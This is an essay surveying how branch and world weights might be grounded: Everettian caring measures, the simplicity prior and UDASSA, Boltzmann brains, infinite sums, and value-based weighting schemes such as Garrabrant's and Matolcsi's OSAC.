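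Mallah thinks the measure of a branch is the amount of consciousness in it. Alice's choice would then be like giving chocolate to nine people and olives to one, and she should sign because the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. He also thinks this explains what is wrong with "quantum suicide", in which a gambler arranges to die painlessly in every branch where they lose. The survivors are all rich, but there is much less conscious life than before.

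If Mallah is right, physics and an ordinary concern for other people would together explain the weights, and Alice wouldn't need a special principle about branches. But he still has to show that the amount of consciousness is proportional to squared amplitude. He hopes a computational approach will settle this, and says that Everett's unmodified theory would be false if it led to a different rule. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* avoids the problem by changing the physics. It describes a theory with many worlds inside each branch, in which counting worlds gives the right long-run statistics.

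Even a proof that squared amplitude measures conscious life wouldn't settle what Alice should do. Matolcsi thought that eating the same chocolate a second time, with no memory of the first, might add less value than the first time did. Someone who agrees may not think that nine identical lives matter nine times as much as one. And someone who shares Price's concern for victims may refuse to make one successor suffer for the sake of nine others.

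### Can care test a theory?

We also use probabilities to decide whether to believe quantum mechanics, so a caring measure that replaces them must serve this purpose too. Suppose one theory gives the result "down" a squared amplitude of 0.9 and a rival gives it 0.1. Alice measures ten atoms and finds nine down. If only one series of results occurs, the series she saw is 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as likely on the first theory as on the second. But if every series occurs in some branch, both theories imply that somebody will see exactly what she saw.

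Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, argues that Alice's results therefore can't support Everett's version of quantum mechanics. If that theory is true, she learns from them only which branch she is in. Adlam holds that learning where you are in a world shouldn't change your beliefs about what the world as a whole is like. Philosophers who disagree about Sleeping Beauty also disagree about this principle.

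Greaves tried to show that degrees of care can take the place of probability when an agent revises her confidence in theories. Before the measurement, Alice's degree of care for each branch determines which bets she accepts. If she then revised her confidence in the theories in any way except the standard one, a bookmaker could get her to accept a series of bets that would lose her money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't rule out ignoring the results and keeping one's old beliefs.

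Adlam replies that such arguments show at most that Alice should act as if she had certain beliefs, not that she has reason to think those beliefs are true. She also objects to mixing Alice's confidence in a theory, which is about a fact Alice doesn't know, with her caring measure, which is about people Alice is sure will exist. Letting affection for particular people influence one's beliefs about physics is a standard example of irrationality.

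Greaves can answer that the weights come from the theory being tested, not from what Alice happens to care about, but only if rationality fixes the caring measure. The measure is less useful as evidence the more freely agents can choose it. If Alice were free to choose hers, as Wei Dai's reading allows, two people could see the same results and draw opposite conclusions about the same theory just because they cared about different branches.

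Price describes another way of handling the evidence. Everett's theory makes every possible result certain to occur somewhere, so any such result would support it over a theory that makes the result merely likely. Greaves thinks this is absurd and rejects the method. Price thinks the method may be correct, in which case the theory is at fault for being so easy to confirm. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues that we need squared amplitudes to say what a typical observer should expect to see, but that any life in a branch is actual, even if the branches with life have a tiny total squared amplitude. Squared amplitudes may therefore not settle every question about what the existence of life is evidence for.

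Some recent work abandons the attempt to derive probability from rational choice. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) distinguishes approaches that begin with a concept of probability and apply it to quantum mechanics from those that look for something in the physics that the Born rule describes. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) adds the Born rule to Everett's theory as an objective law of probability, just as collapse theories add a law of chance. Alice's 0.9 would then be a fact, and she could test the theory in the usual way. But the theory would lose one of its main attractions, which was that it needed nothing beyond the equation.

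### Mangled worlds

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that physics might make an agent who uses the wrong weights worse off. Branches never completely stop interfering with each other, and in his "mangled worlds" proposal, a large branch can disrupt a much smaller one and destroy the observers in it. Hanson argues that counting the surviving branches equally gives the Born rule. If he is right, the egalitarian would have a definite set of branches to count.

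In a forum discussion of whether measure is part of preference, one participant used this proposal to argue that an agent who weights branches by the tenth power of amplitude, instead of the square, would soon have no branches left in which its decisions had their intended effects.

That goes too far. For Alice's atom, the tenth-power rule gives weights in the ratio 0.9⁵ to 0.1⁵, or 59,049 to 1. An agent who followed the rule would risk ruin in the spin-up branch for a tiny gain in the spin-down branch. If the agent did this with 50 atoms, it would avoid ruin only in the branch where every atom was down. That branch has a squared amplitude of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the agent would lose its influence in branches with more than 99% of the total squared amplitude. But the branch where it succeeds is larger than any other single branch, and so is the least likely to be mangled. The argument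 works better against an agent who favours small branches, since that agent would spend its resources on successors who won't survive.

The reply in the discussion was "So what?" An agent may not care about the branches where it loses influence, and it may be able to affect a world without existing in it, as the person who pays Omega does. Greaves makes a similar point about a person who refuses to care about squared amplitude. He doesn't mind that his successors will tend to die out in the high-weight branches, although this explains why we don't meet many people like him.

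## Can simplicity give every world an objective weight?

Squared amplitudes can be used to weight only branches that share the same physical laws. If Tegmark is right that every mathematical structure exists, there are also infinitely many worlds with other laws. The best-developed proposal for an objective measure over all these worlds gives simpler ones more weight.

### Why a plain total fails

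Suppose I take an umbrella. In infinitely many worlds this keeps a copy of me dry, and in infinitely many others a copy carries the umbrella unnecessarily. The total benefit and the total inconvenience are both infinite, so comparing them gives me no reason to take the umbrella or leave it.

To illustrate the trouble, Matolcsi describes an infinite grid of houses, each containing three happy people and one unhappy person. This grid seems much better than one where every house has one happy person and three unhappy people. But both grids contain infinitely many people of each kind, so the residents could turn one grid into the other just by moving house.

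The problem remains if only one world is real, because there are infinitely many hypotheses about it. For example, it might not rain today because a hippo will drink all the water first, or because a giraffe will. An agent can't just count the hypotheses for and against rain, so it needs weights with a finite total.

### Weight from program length

The simplicity prior gets its weights from computer programs. Take a universal computer, which is one that can imitate any other, and find the shortest program that makes it produce a given world, including the world's laws and starting conditions. Each extra bit in that program halves the world's weight:

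weight of a world ≈ 1 ÷ 2^(length of its shortest program in bits)

A world with a 100-bit program therefore gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of a world with a 110-bit program.

Each extra bit halves the weight because the weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. For a particular 100-bit program, that chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If no program is the beginning of another, each run of tosses produces at most one program, so the weights of all the worlds add up to no more than 1.

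The physicist Markus Müller builds a theory of experience on this idea. His paper *Law without law* (2017) compares three strings of digits. A very short program can print a million zeros, and another can print the first million binary digits of pi. A record of 1,000 coin tosses is much shorter but has no pattern, so a program that prints it has to contain roughly the whole record. Its weight is therefore about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far below that of the two longer strings.

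### From worlds to moments

Weighting whole worlds doesn't make every total finite. Suppose that for each whole number *n* there is a world with a weight of 1 ÷ 2ⁿ that contains 2ⁿ inhabited planets. Each world adds 1 to the weighted number of planets, and there are infinitely many of them, so the total is infinite again.

UDASSA avoids this by applying the same rule to single moments of experience. Wei Dai proposed the theory on a mailing list in the late 1990s. Its best-known summary, *UD + ASSA* by the programmer Hal Finney (2005), reduces it to two parts. The "universal distribution" is the simplicity prior. The "absolute self-selection assumption" is that I should regard my present moment as a random draw from all moments of experience, with weightier moments more likely to be drawn.

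Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of the weight of a moment like mine comes from programs with two parts, one that produces a world and a pointer that locates me in it. Such a program should be much shorter than one that lists everything I am experiencing. If my world takes 1,000 bits and the pointer to me takes 300, my present moment has a weight of about 1 in 2¹³⁰⁰. A moment of somebody in the same world whose pointer takes 310 bits has 1/1,024 of that weight.

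For Finney, this measure is part of the basic structure of reality, which makes it a version of reality fluid. Müller also means his chances to be facts. In his example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a large chance of experiencing a fall next, even if it is too stupid to believe anything.

### What the prior explains

An objective measure of this kind would give us a reason to expect the future to resemble the past. A program for a world where the sun stops rising on 1 June 2026 needs everything in the program for an ordinary world, plus the date and an instruction to stop. If the addition takes 20 bits, that world gets about a millionth of the ordinary world's weight.

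Müller tries in this way to explain why there seem to be laws of nature at all. He starts with an observer's present state, including all its memories, and doesn't assume an external world. He assumes that the easier a possible next state is to compress given the present one, the more likely it is to come next. He proves that, in the long run, the observer will seem to live in a world with simple laws of chance. Observers will also tend to agree about that world, provided they have long enough memories and never forget anything. The theory doesn't yet cover forgetting, so it can't be used to predict what happens to a real person who falls asleep or dies.

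The results of quantum experiments look random, which can be seen as an objection to giving simple moments most of the weight, since that seems to imply a hidden pattern in the results. The usual answer is to let the programs describe probability distributions as well as single outcomes. "Toss a fair coin" is a short program, and it makes ten heads in a row as likely as any other sequence of ten. A program that switches to producing only heads after a long irregular record has to specify when to switch, which takes extra bits. Squared amplitudes can enter the theory in the same way, as a simple rule for drawing outcomes.

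Matolcsi points out another advantage. Suppose a stranger asks me for five dollars and promises to use magic to create an unimaginably large number of happy people. An ordinary expected value calculation might favor paying even if I think the promise is almost certainly false, because the number of people could be large enough to make up for the low probability. Under UDASSA, all moments together have a weight of at most 1. If I and people in very similar situations have a billionth of that weight, and there is a limit to how good a moment can be, then what the stranger does could matter at most about a billion times as much as what happens to us.

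### Boltzmann brains

UDASSA's best-known success concerns Boltzmann brains, the chance-formed brains with false memories that worried Yudkowsky. In some cosmological models, the universe eventually contains only thinly spread particles and lasts forever, and every so often the particles form an exact copy of my brain. Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber ordinary people, so if I simply count observers, I am almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

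*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes what Carroll calls the "cognitive instability" of this conclusion. I believe in the soup because of physics I remember learning, but if I am a Boltzmann brain, I never learned any physics. Some physicists therefore reject any model that predicts too many such brains.

UDASSA seems to solve the problem without changing the cosmology. Suppose only one in 2ᴺ arrangements of the soup contains my brain, where *N* is comparable to the number of atoms in the brain. A pointer to the time and place of that copy then takes about *N* bits. The pointer to the ordinary me, on a planet about 13 billion years after the Big Bang, takes far fewer, so Matolcsi initially concluded that all the Boltzmann brains together had practically no weight.

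In the discussion of Matolcsi's 2026 essay, a reader pointed out that a shorter program could find a Boltzmann copy of me by locating the ordinary me and then searching the soup for the first match. This takes only a few more bits than locating the ordinary me, however rare the match is. Matolcsi accepted the correction and suggested a difference of about 20 bits, which would give my Boltzmann copies about a millionth of my weight. He thought this was still small enough to ignore, especially as there is little anyone can do for a brain that is about to fall apart. But he also found it unreasonable for the copies to get even that much weight just because a program can use me to find them.

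The gap of 20 bits also depends on the choice of universal computer. The same reader noted that some universal computers would have the search built in, so a program would need extra instructions to avoid it. On those computers, the Boltzmann brains would have more weight than I do, and no amount of further observation would change that.

Other defences rely less on the length of a pointer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem would arise even in a universe without any Boltzmann brains, because people have no reason to trust their memories unless they prefer simple explanations. Anyone with that preference will make ordinary predictions even in a universe they know is full of Boltzmann brains, so the number of brains is no reason to reject a cosmological model. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which develops Müller's approach, likewise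 says that I shouldn't bet on a Boltzmann brain's future just because there are many such brains, but adds that it would be too strong to claim this eliminates the problem for cosmology as a whole.

### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose Computer A has a built-in command for an operation that the laws of World 1 use constantly, while Computer B has one for an operation that the laws of World 2 use. The shortest programs might then be as follows:

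| | Computer A | Computer B |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100 bits | 110 bits |
| World 2 | 110 bits | 100 bits |
| World with more weight | World 1, by 1,024 to 1 | World 2, by 1,024 to 1 |

Two computers can give the same world different weights, but only up to a factor that is the same for every world, because each can run the other's programs using a translator of fixed length. Finney takes this as a sign that the universal distribution is a natural choice, and perhaps the only one.

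For predictions, a fixed factor hardly matters once there is enough evidence. Suppose someone is unsure whether they live in World 1 or World 2, and each observation they make is twice as likely in World 1. After 30 observations, a user of Computer A favours World 1 by 2⁴⁰ to 1 and a user of Computer B favours it by 2²⁰ to 1, so both are practically certain that they live in World 1. But if both worlds exist and an altruist has to decide which to help, no observation will settle the question, because the altruist already knows that both exist. Users of the two computers will therefore always disagree about which world to help.

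Müller agrees that nobody can single out a correct computer, even in principle. His theory makes only those predictions that hold whichever universal computer is used. He compares this to the move from Newton's physics to quantum theory, when physicists had to accept that nature doesn't determine the result of each experiment. Perhaps nature doesn't determine exact probabilities either. This is a reasonable position for a physicist who has plenty of data, but it doesn't tell the altruist how much weight to give each world.

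Wei Dai gave up UDASSA partly for this reason. In posts from 2007, which he later collected as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he wrote that we don't even know what a justification for choosing one universal computer would look like. He also objected that computation covers only a small part of mathematics. Finney's *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005) had already described Wei Dai's example of a device that could tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this, so the universal distribution gives worlds with such a device a probability of zero. That is too confident unless we are certain that such worlds can't exist. Wei Dai tried basing the measure on descriptions in set theory instead, but then he had to choose a set theory.

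Wei Dai also objected to treating my present moment as a random draw. In his example, a mad scientist has uploaded me to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of me. Every copy must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and the scientist will support my family if the guess is right. Suppose each result of the die occurs in a different universe. There are 91 copies of me in the universe with a 0 and one in each of the other nine, so a random copy has a 91% chance of being in the universe with a 0. But if I guess "no", my family gets support in nine universes instead of one. Wei Dai would guess "no", and concluded that the weight of the outcomes he could affect mattered, while the weight of his own moment was irrelevant. He no longer saw why the weight of those outcomes had to be objective.

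A defender can accept the guess and keep the probability, as in the case of the marbles, because my family is paid for only once per universe. But it isn't obvious what UDASSA implies, even in such a simple case. One reader questioned whether it implies 91%, since a pointer to one of 91 copies needs about 6.5 extra bits to specify which one, and this would cancel the effect of the copying and leave 10%. Finney, however, says that exact copies do add weight.

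### Are people worth more if they are easier to find?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is open to the simplicity prior as an account of ideal reasoning, but doubts that it helps much with questions about who or where one is. To apply it, we would have to know the shortest pointer to each person, and he thinks we have almost no idea what that is. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, if the pointer picks out each awakening separately and equally easily, Beauty's probability of heads is 1/3. If it means "choose one of her awakenings at random", the probability is 1/2. He suspects that people choose whichever pointer gives the answer they already wanted.

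Carlsmith also finds the consequences unattractive when we do know the pointers. He imagines identical people waking up in numbered rooms, and a pointer that picks out each person by room number in binary. Room 1 takes one digit and Room 2 takes two. Each extra digit divides the weight by three, so a person who might be in either room should be 75% confident of being in Room 1. Now someone offers both people a bet that wins $30 in Room 1 and loses $70 in Room 2. Each values it at 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5 and accepts, and together they lose $40. Carlsmith can't see what the number on the door has to do with who anyone is likely to be. If the weights represent importance instead of probability, he thinks they amount to a strange prejudice against people in rooms with high numbers.

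He grants that some inequality may be unavoidable when there are infinitely many people, and that UDASSA at least gives them definite weights. This is a reason to accept some unequal measure, but not to make it depend on door numbers. Overall, he thinks UDASSA deserves more work but is too fragile to guide important decisions.

Matolcsi's obelisk case, which he credits to a comment by two other forum members, shows what might happen if people tried to exploit the rule. Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ civilisations in our universe, and it takes 60 bits to specify one by its position. The description "the one with the largest golden obelisk" might take only 40. By building that obelisk, a civilisation would multiply the weight of its people's experiences by about a million, so a party held around it would be enormously important. Every other civilisation has the same incentive, so they all pour their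 resources into larger obelisks. They might agree to stop, but Matolcsi expects that some would cheat. He also thinks a real race would involve something less comical, such as calculating very distant digits of pi.

In his other case, the people of a universe that is running out of energy design a better one, where life can go on forever, and write a program for it that includes uploads of their own brains. They can't run the program, because it would take infinite time, and it is so long that the better world has almost no weight. So they print it out and cover the galaxies with copies. A much shorter program can now produce the better world by generating their universe, finding the most common text in it, and running that text. This gives the better world much more weight, although nobody has run the program.

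These cases are especially awkward for someone who thinks the weights measure how real things are, because it is hard to believe that people could make themselves more real by building a monument, or make another world more real by printing its program. Readers of Matolcsi's essay suggested using Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which counts the time a program takes to run as well as its length. As Matolcsi understood it, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so doubling the time adds only one bit to the penalty. Aliens who lived 6 billion years after the Big Bang would have an advantage of about one bit over us, which we could easily offset by building a bigger obelisk. The penalty would hardly affect the summoned world either, because the printed program already contains its inhabitants, who can start living as soon as it runs.

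One reader replied that a program might have to simulate the whole future of the universe to find its largest obelisk or most common text. Matolcsi answered that the ordinary explanation of our experience also requires a huge amount of computation. A penalty on computation strong enough to rule out his two cases might also favour strange hypotheses, such as the world having begun yesterday.

He also has a more basic doubt that anything could count as evidence of how reality fluid is distributed. If the far side of my room had very little of it, I would notice no difference when I walked over there. Müller's chances are less vulnerable to this objection because they govern what an observer sees next, and Müller hopes that success in ordinary physics would indirectly support his theory's predictions about stranger cases. But that success would support only the predictions that are the same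 for every universal computer, so we still couldn't use it to decide how much to help World 1 rather than World 2.

### Adding up everything after all

Schmied's proposal in *PSA* to do without a measure relies on the hyperreal sums in Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite*. Ord represents an endless sum by the sequence of its running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, which represent an infinite number he calls ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … is ω − 1. On this method, planting one more apple tree in an infinite world increases the world's value by exactly the value of that tree.

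This also lets us say that moving people around can change how good a universe is. Ord compares a universe where 99% of the people on every planet are happy with one where 99% are miserable. If we add up happiness by starting at one place and expanding outwards, the mostly happy universe is infinitely better, even though the usual way of comparing infinite sets implies that both universes have the same number of happy people and the same number of miserable people.

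The drawback, which Schmied concedes, is that the sum depends on the order of the worlds. Suppose taking my umbrella is worth +1 in infinitely many worlds and −1 in infinitely many others. If I list two good worlds for every bad one, the running totals go 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, … and the sum is about ω/3. If I list two bad worlds for every good one, it is about −ω/3. Both lists contain the same worlds, but I should take the umbrella according to the first and leave it according to the second.

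Ord shows why no cleverer method will remove the problem. Putting a zero in front of the stream of benefits 1, 2, 3, … seems only to delay the benefits, which shouldn't change their total value. But the new stream, 0, 1, 2, …, is also what we get by subtracting 1 from every term of the original, which surely makes things worse. A theory that ranks a stream lower whenever some terms are worse and none are better can't also treat all infinite rearrangements of a stream as equally good. Ord says he can't see how to apply his method to an infinite set of people without using their positions in space. Even then he needs a central point to start from, which physical space doesn't seem to have.

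Schmied doesn't think this is a reason to give up. He argues that rearranging an infinite list means matching its members one to one with themselves, and that matching infinite sets this way is how people concluded that infinity plus one equals infinity. Anyone who rejects that conclusion should expect the order to matter. This explains well why the value changes, but not which order to use. One of his readers asked where an order could come from, if not from space and time. The reader also found pairs of streams where putting a zero in front of both turns a tie into an infinite difference.

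Another objection is that counting worlds gives the wrong odds for a biased coin, because one world with heads and one with tails would make the two results equally likely. Schmied answered that he would use quantum mechanics' own measure within a universe and count only whole universes, or more exactly all computations that lead to what he has observed. His critic replied that the simplicity prior doesn't need separate rules for the two levels, because updating it on experience gives the right odds for the coin. Schmied conceded that his approach doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains.

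He hopes that simple worlds will still dominate the sum without anyone giving them extra weight, because they may occur more often among all possible computations. He also suspects that the only principled order for the sum may come from a universal computer. But "more often" has no definite meaning in an infinite collection without an order, and Computer A and Computer B may list the same worlds in different orders.

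## What happens when an agent sets the weights by its own values?

If no observation can determine which universal computer an agent should use, the agent might as well openly base its weights on its values. Scott Garrabrant described such an agent in 2014 in *Preferences without Existence*, an imaginary conversation between two people.

One speaker describes creatures that have evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The creatures have built a civilisation, and one of them has found a way to kill everyone in their world. The other speaker hopes they will survive, even after hearing that nobody will ever see the result and that the computers have stopped running the simulation. This speaker cares about what would happen to the creatures, which the rule still determines. But the hope fades a good deal when the speaker learns that the rule takes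 millions of bits to write down, because the speaker finds simple worlds more beautiful and more important.

Garrabrant shares this outlook. He thinks that none of Tegmark's mathematical worlds exists more than another or is more likely to be the real one. He therefore weights each world by how much he cares about it, which depends on how simple the world is.

### Expecting without believing

An agent who sets the weights by his own values can still act as if he had ordinary expectations about the future. Benya Fallenstein (2014) points out in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* that our world has a mathematically possible continuation in which purple pumpkins are about to fall from the sky. Suppose it takes 20 extra bits to describe the pumpkins, so that Garrabrant cares about that world 1/1,048,576 as much as about the ordinary one. A reinforced roof costs 1 and would save 1,000 if the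 pumpkins fell. Its weighted benefit is 1,000 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.001, so he doesn't build it. Someone who believes there is one chance in a million of pumpkins does the same sum and makes the same decision.

Like the updateless walker, Garrabrant can learn from experience without revising any weights. "Build a roof if pumpkins start to fall" is a good policy because it has no downside in worlds where they never do.

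Fallenstein finds one consequence unsettling. Even if physicists discovered a very simple theory that fitted every experiment, we wouldn't know that running it would produce us. It might produce a world without orchids, and we might have them only because somebody interfered in the Earth's history. Physicists in either world would find that the theory fitted. So many complicated worlds merely look simple that ours is probably one of them. Garrabrant should still act as though it were simple, because if everyone like him does so, the ones who really live in simple worlds will do well, and he cares about them most.

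One of Fallenstein's readers saw an earlier problem. Most worlds don't look simple, the reader argued, so if all of them are equally real, we should be astonished to find ourselves in an orderly one, and any theory that leads us to expect order has a big advantage. Garrabrant answers this kind of question by saying that "unlikely" already assumes a measure on worlds, which he denies exists. His position is consistent, but unlike a believer in reality fluid, he can't count the order around us as evidence for his view.

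### Is this unfair to people in complicated worlds?

People whose world takes 20 more bits to describe suffer as much as anyone else, yet their world gets about a millionth of the care. In the discussion of Fallenstein's post, forum member kokotajlod suspected that Garrabrant himself would once have condemned this as "physics racism".

Garrabrant replied that he does treat worlds equally. If a computer runs endless tapes of binary digits and reads only as much of each tape as it needs, a world with a 3-digit program appears on the 1/8 of tapes that begin with that program. A world with a 5-digit program appears on 1/32 of all tapes. So if we care equally about every tape, the first world gets four times as much care as the second.

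But each world has infinitely many tapes, so saying that one collection is four times as large assumes a measure. Garrabrant accepts this. He believes no measure is correct and has picked the one that feels uniform to him.

### A voice from the sky

Fallenstein agrees that Garrabrant's multiverse is the most reasonable guess about reality and that simpler worlds matter more, but thinks Garrabrant gives them too much extra weight. If Garrabrant is right, there are worlds where a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse without a measure. Describing the voice might take 100 extra bits, which would make such a world about 10³⁰ times less important than an otherwise identical world where nobody hears anything. Hardly anyone cares that much less about billions of people because they heard a voice, since an ordinary world plus one odd event is still a fairly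 simple idea to a human being.

This affects what Fallenstein should do now, because existence might be objective after all, and then knowing what exists would be extremely important. Fallenstein considers acting as if existence is objective until something obviously disorderly happens, and only then switching to Garrabrant's view. Suppose Garrabrant has a 90% chance of being right. Acting on the correct view is worth 1 if he is right and 5 if existence is objective, and acting on the wrong view is worth nothing. Following Garrabrant from the start is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If program length sets the weights, worlds with a disorderly event hardly count, and waiting is worth only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. But if those worlds have half the total weight, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so it is the better plan.

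A reader objected that a voice announcing the opposite would be just as strange, and that either would most likely be a prank or a hallucination. Fallenstein agreed that the opposite message would be equally disorderly. The plan can still work, since any disorderly event could serve as the signal to switch.

Garrabrant thought his tapes might remove the worry. He suggested that the rest of the worry was a feeling that a million copies of the same good thing are worth less than a million different good things. He thought perhaps we shouldn't extend that feeling from one world to many. Fallenstein didn't think this addressed the point. A single odd event can make a program much longer without making the world seem much more complicated to us, however we divide up the tapes.

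Wei Dai, replying to Fallenstein, doubted that we care about simplicity as such. The simplicity prior was originally attractive because it is never too far from the right prior, whatever that is, so its predictions become right after enough observations. He suggests that care works similarly, because a brain contains a finite amount of information and so its distribution of care over worlds can't differ too much from some simplicity prior. If the rule for a person's care fits into a program of *n* bits, the simplicity prior gives every world at least roughly 1/2ⁿ of the weight that the person gives it. An agent that uses the simplicity prior will therefore look sensible to us even if its values are wrong by our standards.

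This explains why Garrabrant's weights seem natural, but it doesn't support them. The rule in a person's brain may be very long, which would make 1/2ⁿ tiny. Observations also correct a person's predictions but not how much they care about each world, as in the case of the altruist with two worlds to help. Wei Dai concluded that the simplicity prior may be a distraction. He thought we first need to know what it means to say that people have, or should have, certain values.

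Nesov thought that much of the confusion came from talking about worlds at all. An agent decides by its own map, so agents with the same map will do the same thing even if they are in different worlds. The agent therefore has no use for the distinction between those worlds or for the lengths of their programs. Its preference for simplicity is in how it revises its map, probably because creatures that expected things to happen because they had never happened before died out. Nesov admitted that he was relying on his own preference for simplicity when he chose this explanation over one involving magic.

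His account works well for pumpkins, since false expectations get animals killed, but it helps less with the civilisation in the Game of Life. Our ancestors' survival never depended on how much they cared about a world they could never affect, so we can't use natural selection to judge whether Garrabrant or Fallenstein has the better weights.

### Why not care only about the worlds where I win?

An agent that sets the weights by its own values may be tempted to favour pleasant worlds. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* pointed out that under the weights scientists use, horrible things can happen to the agent, such as being killed. The commenter asked why, if no fact makes those weights right, the agent shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything turns out as it wants. The commenter also saw no reason to favour simple worlds over the infinitely many others,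 including those where people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin is covered in red paint.

Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding of what a weight does. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and pays $1 million if it wins, and the winning worlds have one two-millionth of the total weight by ordinary standards. The ticket is then worth $0.50 − $1 = −$0.50. A wishful gambler who gives the winning worlds half of the total weight values the ticket at $499,999 and buys it. Buying it doesn't help the versions of the gambler who lose. The gambler just cares less about what happens to them, which is different from wanting more strongly to win. Someone who gave weight only to worlds where the money arrives whatever anyone does would have no reason to buy a ticket or do anything else to get money.

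But another part of the objection is the question of why I shouldn't stop minding. Wei Dai answers that people don't have the wishful prior. They care about worlds where things go badly and want to make them better, and they keep their prior for the same reason they don't change their utility function to give everything infinite utility. He thinks ordinary wishful thinking is a mistake in reasoning, in which the brain rewards us for expecting good things and so we miscalculate what our own prior implies. He then asked the commenter to imagine a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, and to say whether they would put all their money into lottery tickets. If they would carry on much as before, he asked, "don't you already care more about worlds that are simple?"

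The commenter called this a good point but suggested another reason for not buying the tickets. Everyone has wished for something that didn't happen, and those memories are evidence that my experiences will keep following the ordinary pattern. Someone who reasons like this could accept Wei Dai's second reading, on which the weights are beliefs about which world I am in. That person would ignore the lottery too, so even if people would carry on as before, that doesn't show that their weights are degrees of care.

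Even if the weights measure how much an agent cares about each world, Wei Dai's reply describes them without justifying them. It reassures people who already care about the losing worlds that they have no reason to stop. It gives someone who is indifferent to those worlds no reason to care, though they may learn from it that their indifference is unusual.

Kokotajlod made a related complaint in the discussion of Fallenstein's post. Suppose everything physically possible happens somewhere, and I insist that a teapot is orbiting between Mars and Jupiter. When you say this is absurdly unlikely, I answer that infinitely many copies of me live in solar systems with such a teapot, and that those are the copies I care about. If a theory's defender can choose values to match, they can make the theory fit any behaviour, sensible or not. Kokotajlod suspected that Garrabrant didn't value simplicity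 and only wished he did, for the sake of an elegant theory. On this view, Garrabrant would surely go back to valuing every world equally if somebody proved that an objective measure favoured simple worlds.

Garrabrant agreed that he would adopt an objective measure if there were one, and said it would replace his own weights, so he wouldn't count simplicity twice. He also agreed that nothing objective separates his weights from those of the person with the teapot. But he feels the same way about killing, which from his point of view really is bad and would still be bad if he came to think otherwise. He thinks simple worlds really do matter more in the same way.

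Kokotajlod replied that this made it too easy for a theory to fit ordinary life. That is a fair criticism of Garrabrant's theory of what exists, because suitable values would produce the same sensible behaviour under almost any theory, so his behaviour is no evidence for his own. It is a weaker criticism of his values, since nobody has to prove a theory of existence before caring about something.

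### Matolcsi's shares of care

Matolcsi agrees that the weights are values but doubts that simplicity should determine nearly all of them. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he says he could just as well rank worlds by how dramatic they are, giving ½ to the most dramatic, ¼ to the next and so on. He thinks it is cheating to start from simplicity, which appeals to us only because we have already seen simple physics succeed. If God spoke from a burning bush and explained convincingly that this is the most just and merciful world, full of spirits and miracles, it would be strange to walk away because one had already picked a mathematical prior.

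His alternative is called OSAC, for "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care". An agent that follows it does five things:

1. It lists the distributions it cares about. A distribution is a way of spreading weight over worlds and the moments in them, such as one that favours moments soon after the Big Bang.
2. It gives each distribution a share of its care, according to its values.
3. It caps the value that each distribution can supply. A distribution with a 2% share never supplies more than 2% of everything the agent wants, even if space turns out to contain a hundred times as many stars as the agent thought.
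4. It works out how much an act would improve each distribution, including the effects of similar decisions by similar agents elsewhere. Raising the 2% distribution from 0.002 to 0.003 of its maximum contributes 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002.
5. It adds up the contributions and picks the act with the highest total.

The cap prevents any distribution from dominating the agent's decisions through infinite rewards. Matolcsi estimates that about 1/10,000 of his influence on what he values comes from acting as if an existing religion were true, and the promise of an eternal heaven doesn't increase that fraction. Influence is different from care, since a distribution can have a large share of his care but hardly affect his choices if he can do little for it.

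### How 0.1% becomes 99%

Matolcsi gives mathematically simple worlds only about 0.1% of his care. The rest goes to distributions he calls "mystical", which favour worlds such as the most dramatic, the best or the worst. His observations don't change these shares, but they do affect what he should do. For example, an agent that cares both about worlds full of dragons and about worlds without them should get a sword if it has seen a lot of dragons.

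To help a dramatic world from one as orderly as ours, he needs a roundabout story. Perhaps a god in the most dramatic world raises his heirs in a plain one and will later call them up to help. Matolcsi gives a weight of 0.1% to the idea that simple-looking physics, of all things, is the way to reach whichever world he has in mind. He then divides by four because such stories are unnatural. His influence comes to:

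simple worlds, directly: 0.001

mystical worlds, through the roundabout stories: 0.999 × 0.001 × ¼ ≈ 0.00025

The second figure is 20% of the total. He lowers it to 10% because he seems to live at a crucial time for the future. If the world is what it appears to be, that gives him far more influence than a medieval peasant, but a god choosing heirs might be just as interested in the peasant. He then lowers it to 1% because he has almost no idea what would do any good in the worlds of these stories. The other 99% of his influence is on worlds that run on something like ordinary physics. For the sake of the 1%, he thinks he should maybe call his grandparents a bit more often, and he tries to become wiser and more virtuous, which should be useful in any world.

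Matolcsi admits that he made up the 0.1%, but says it doesn't matter because it appears on both sides of the calculation. He is right as long as the two numbers are equal. If we put 1% in both places, the roundabout stories still get about 20%. But if he keeps 0.1% as his own care for simple worlds and raises the chance that a god would have such a taste to 1%, the stories get 71%. If his later steps then reduce the odds by the same factors as before, the stories end up with about 9% instead of 1%. A reader asked why the two numbers should be related. Matolcsi answered that both depend on how weird it is to single out mathematically simple physics, which is reasonable but hardly requires them to be equal.

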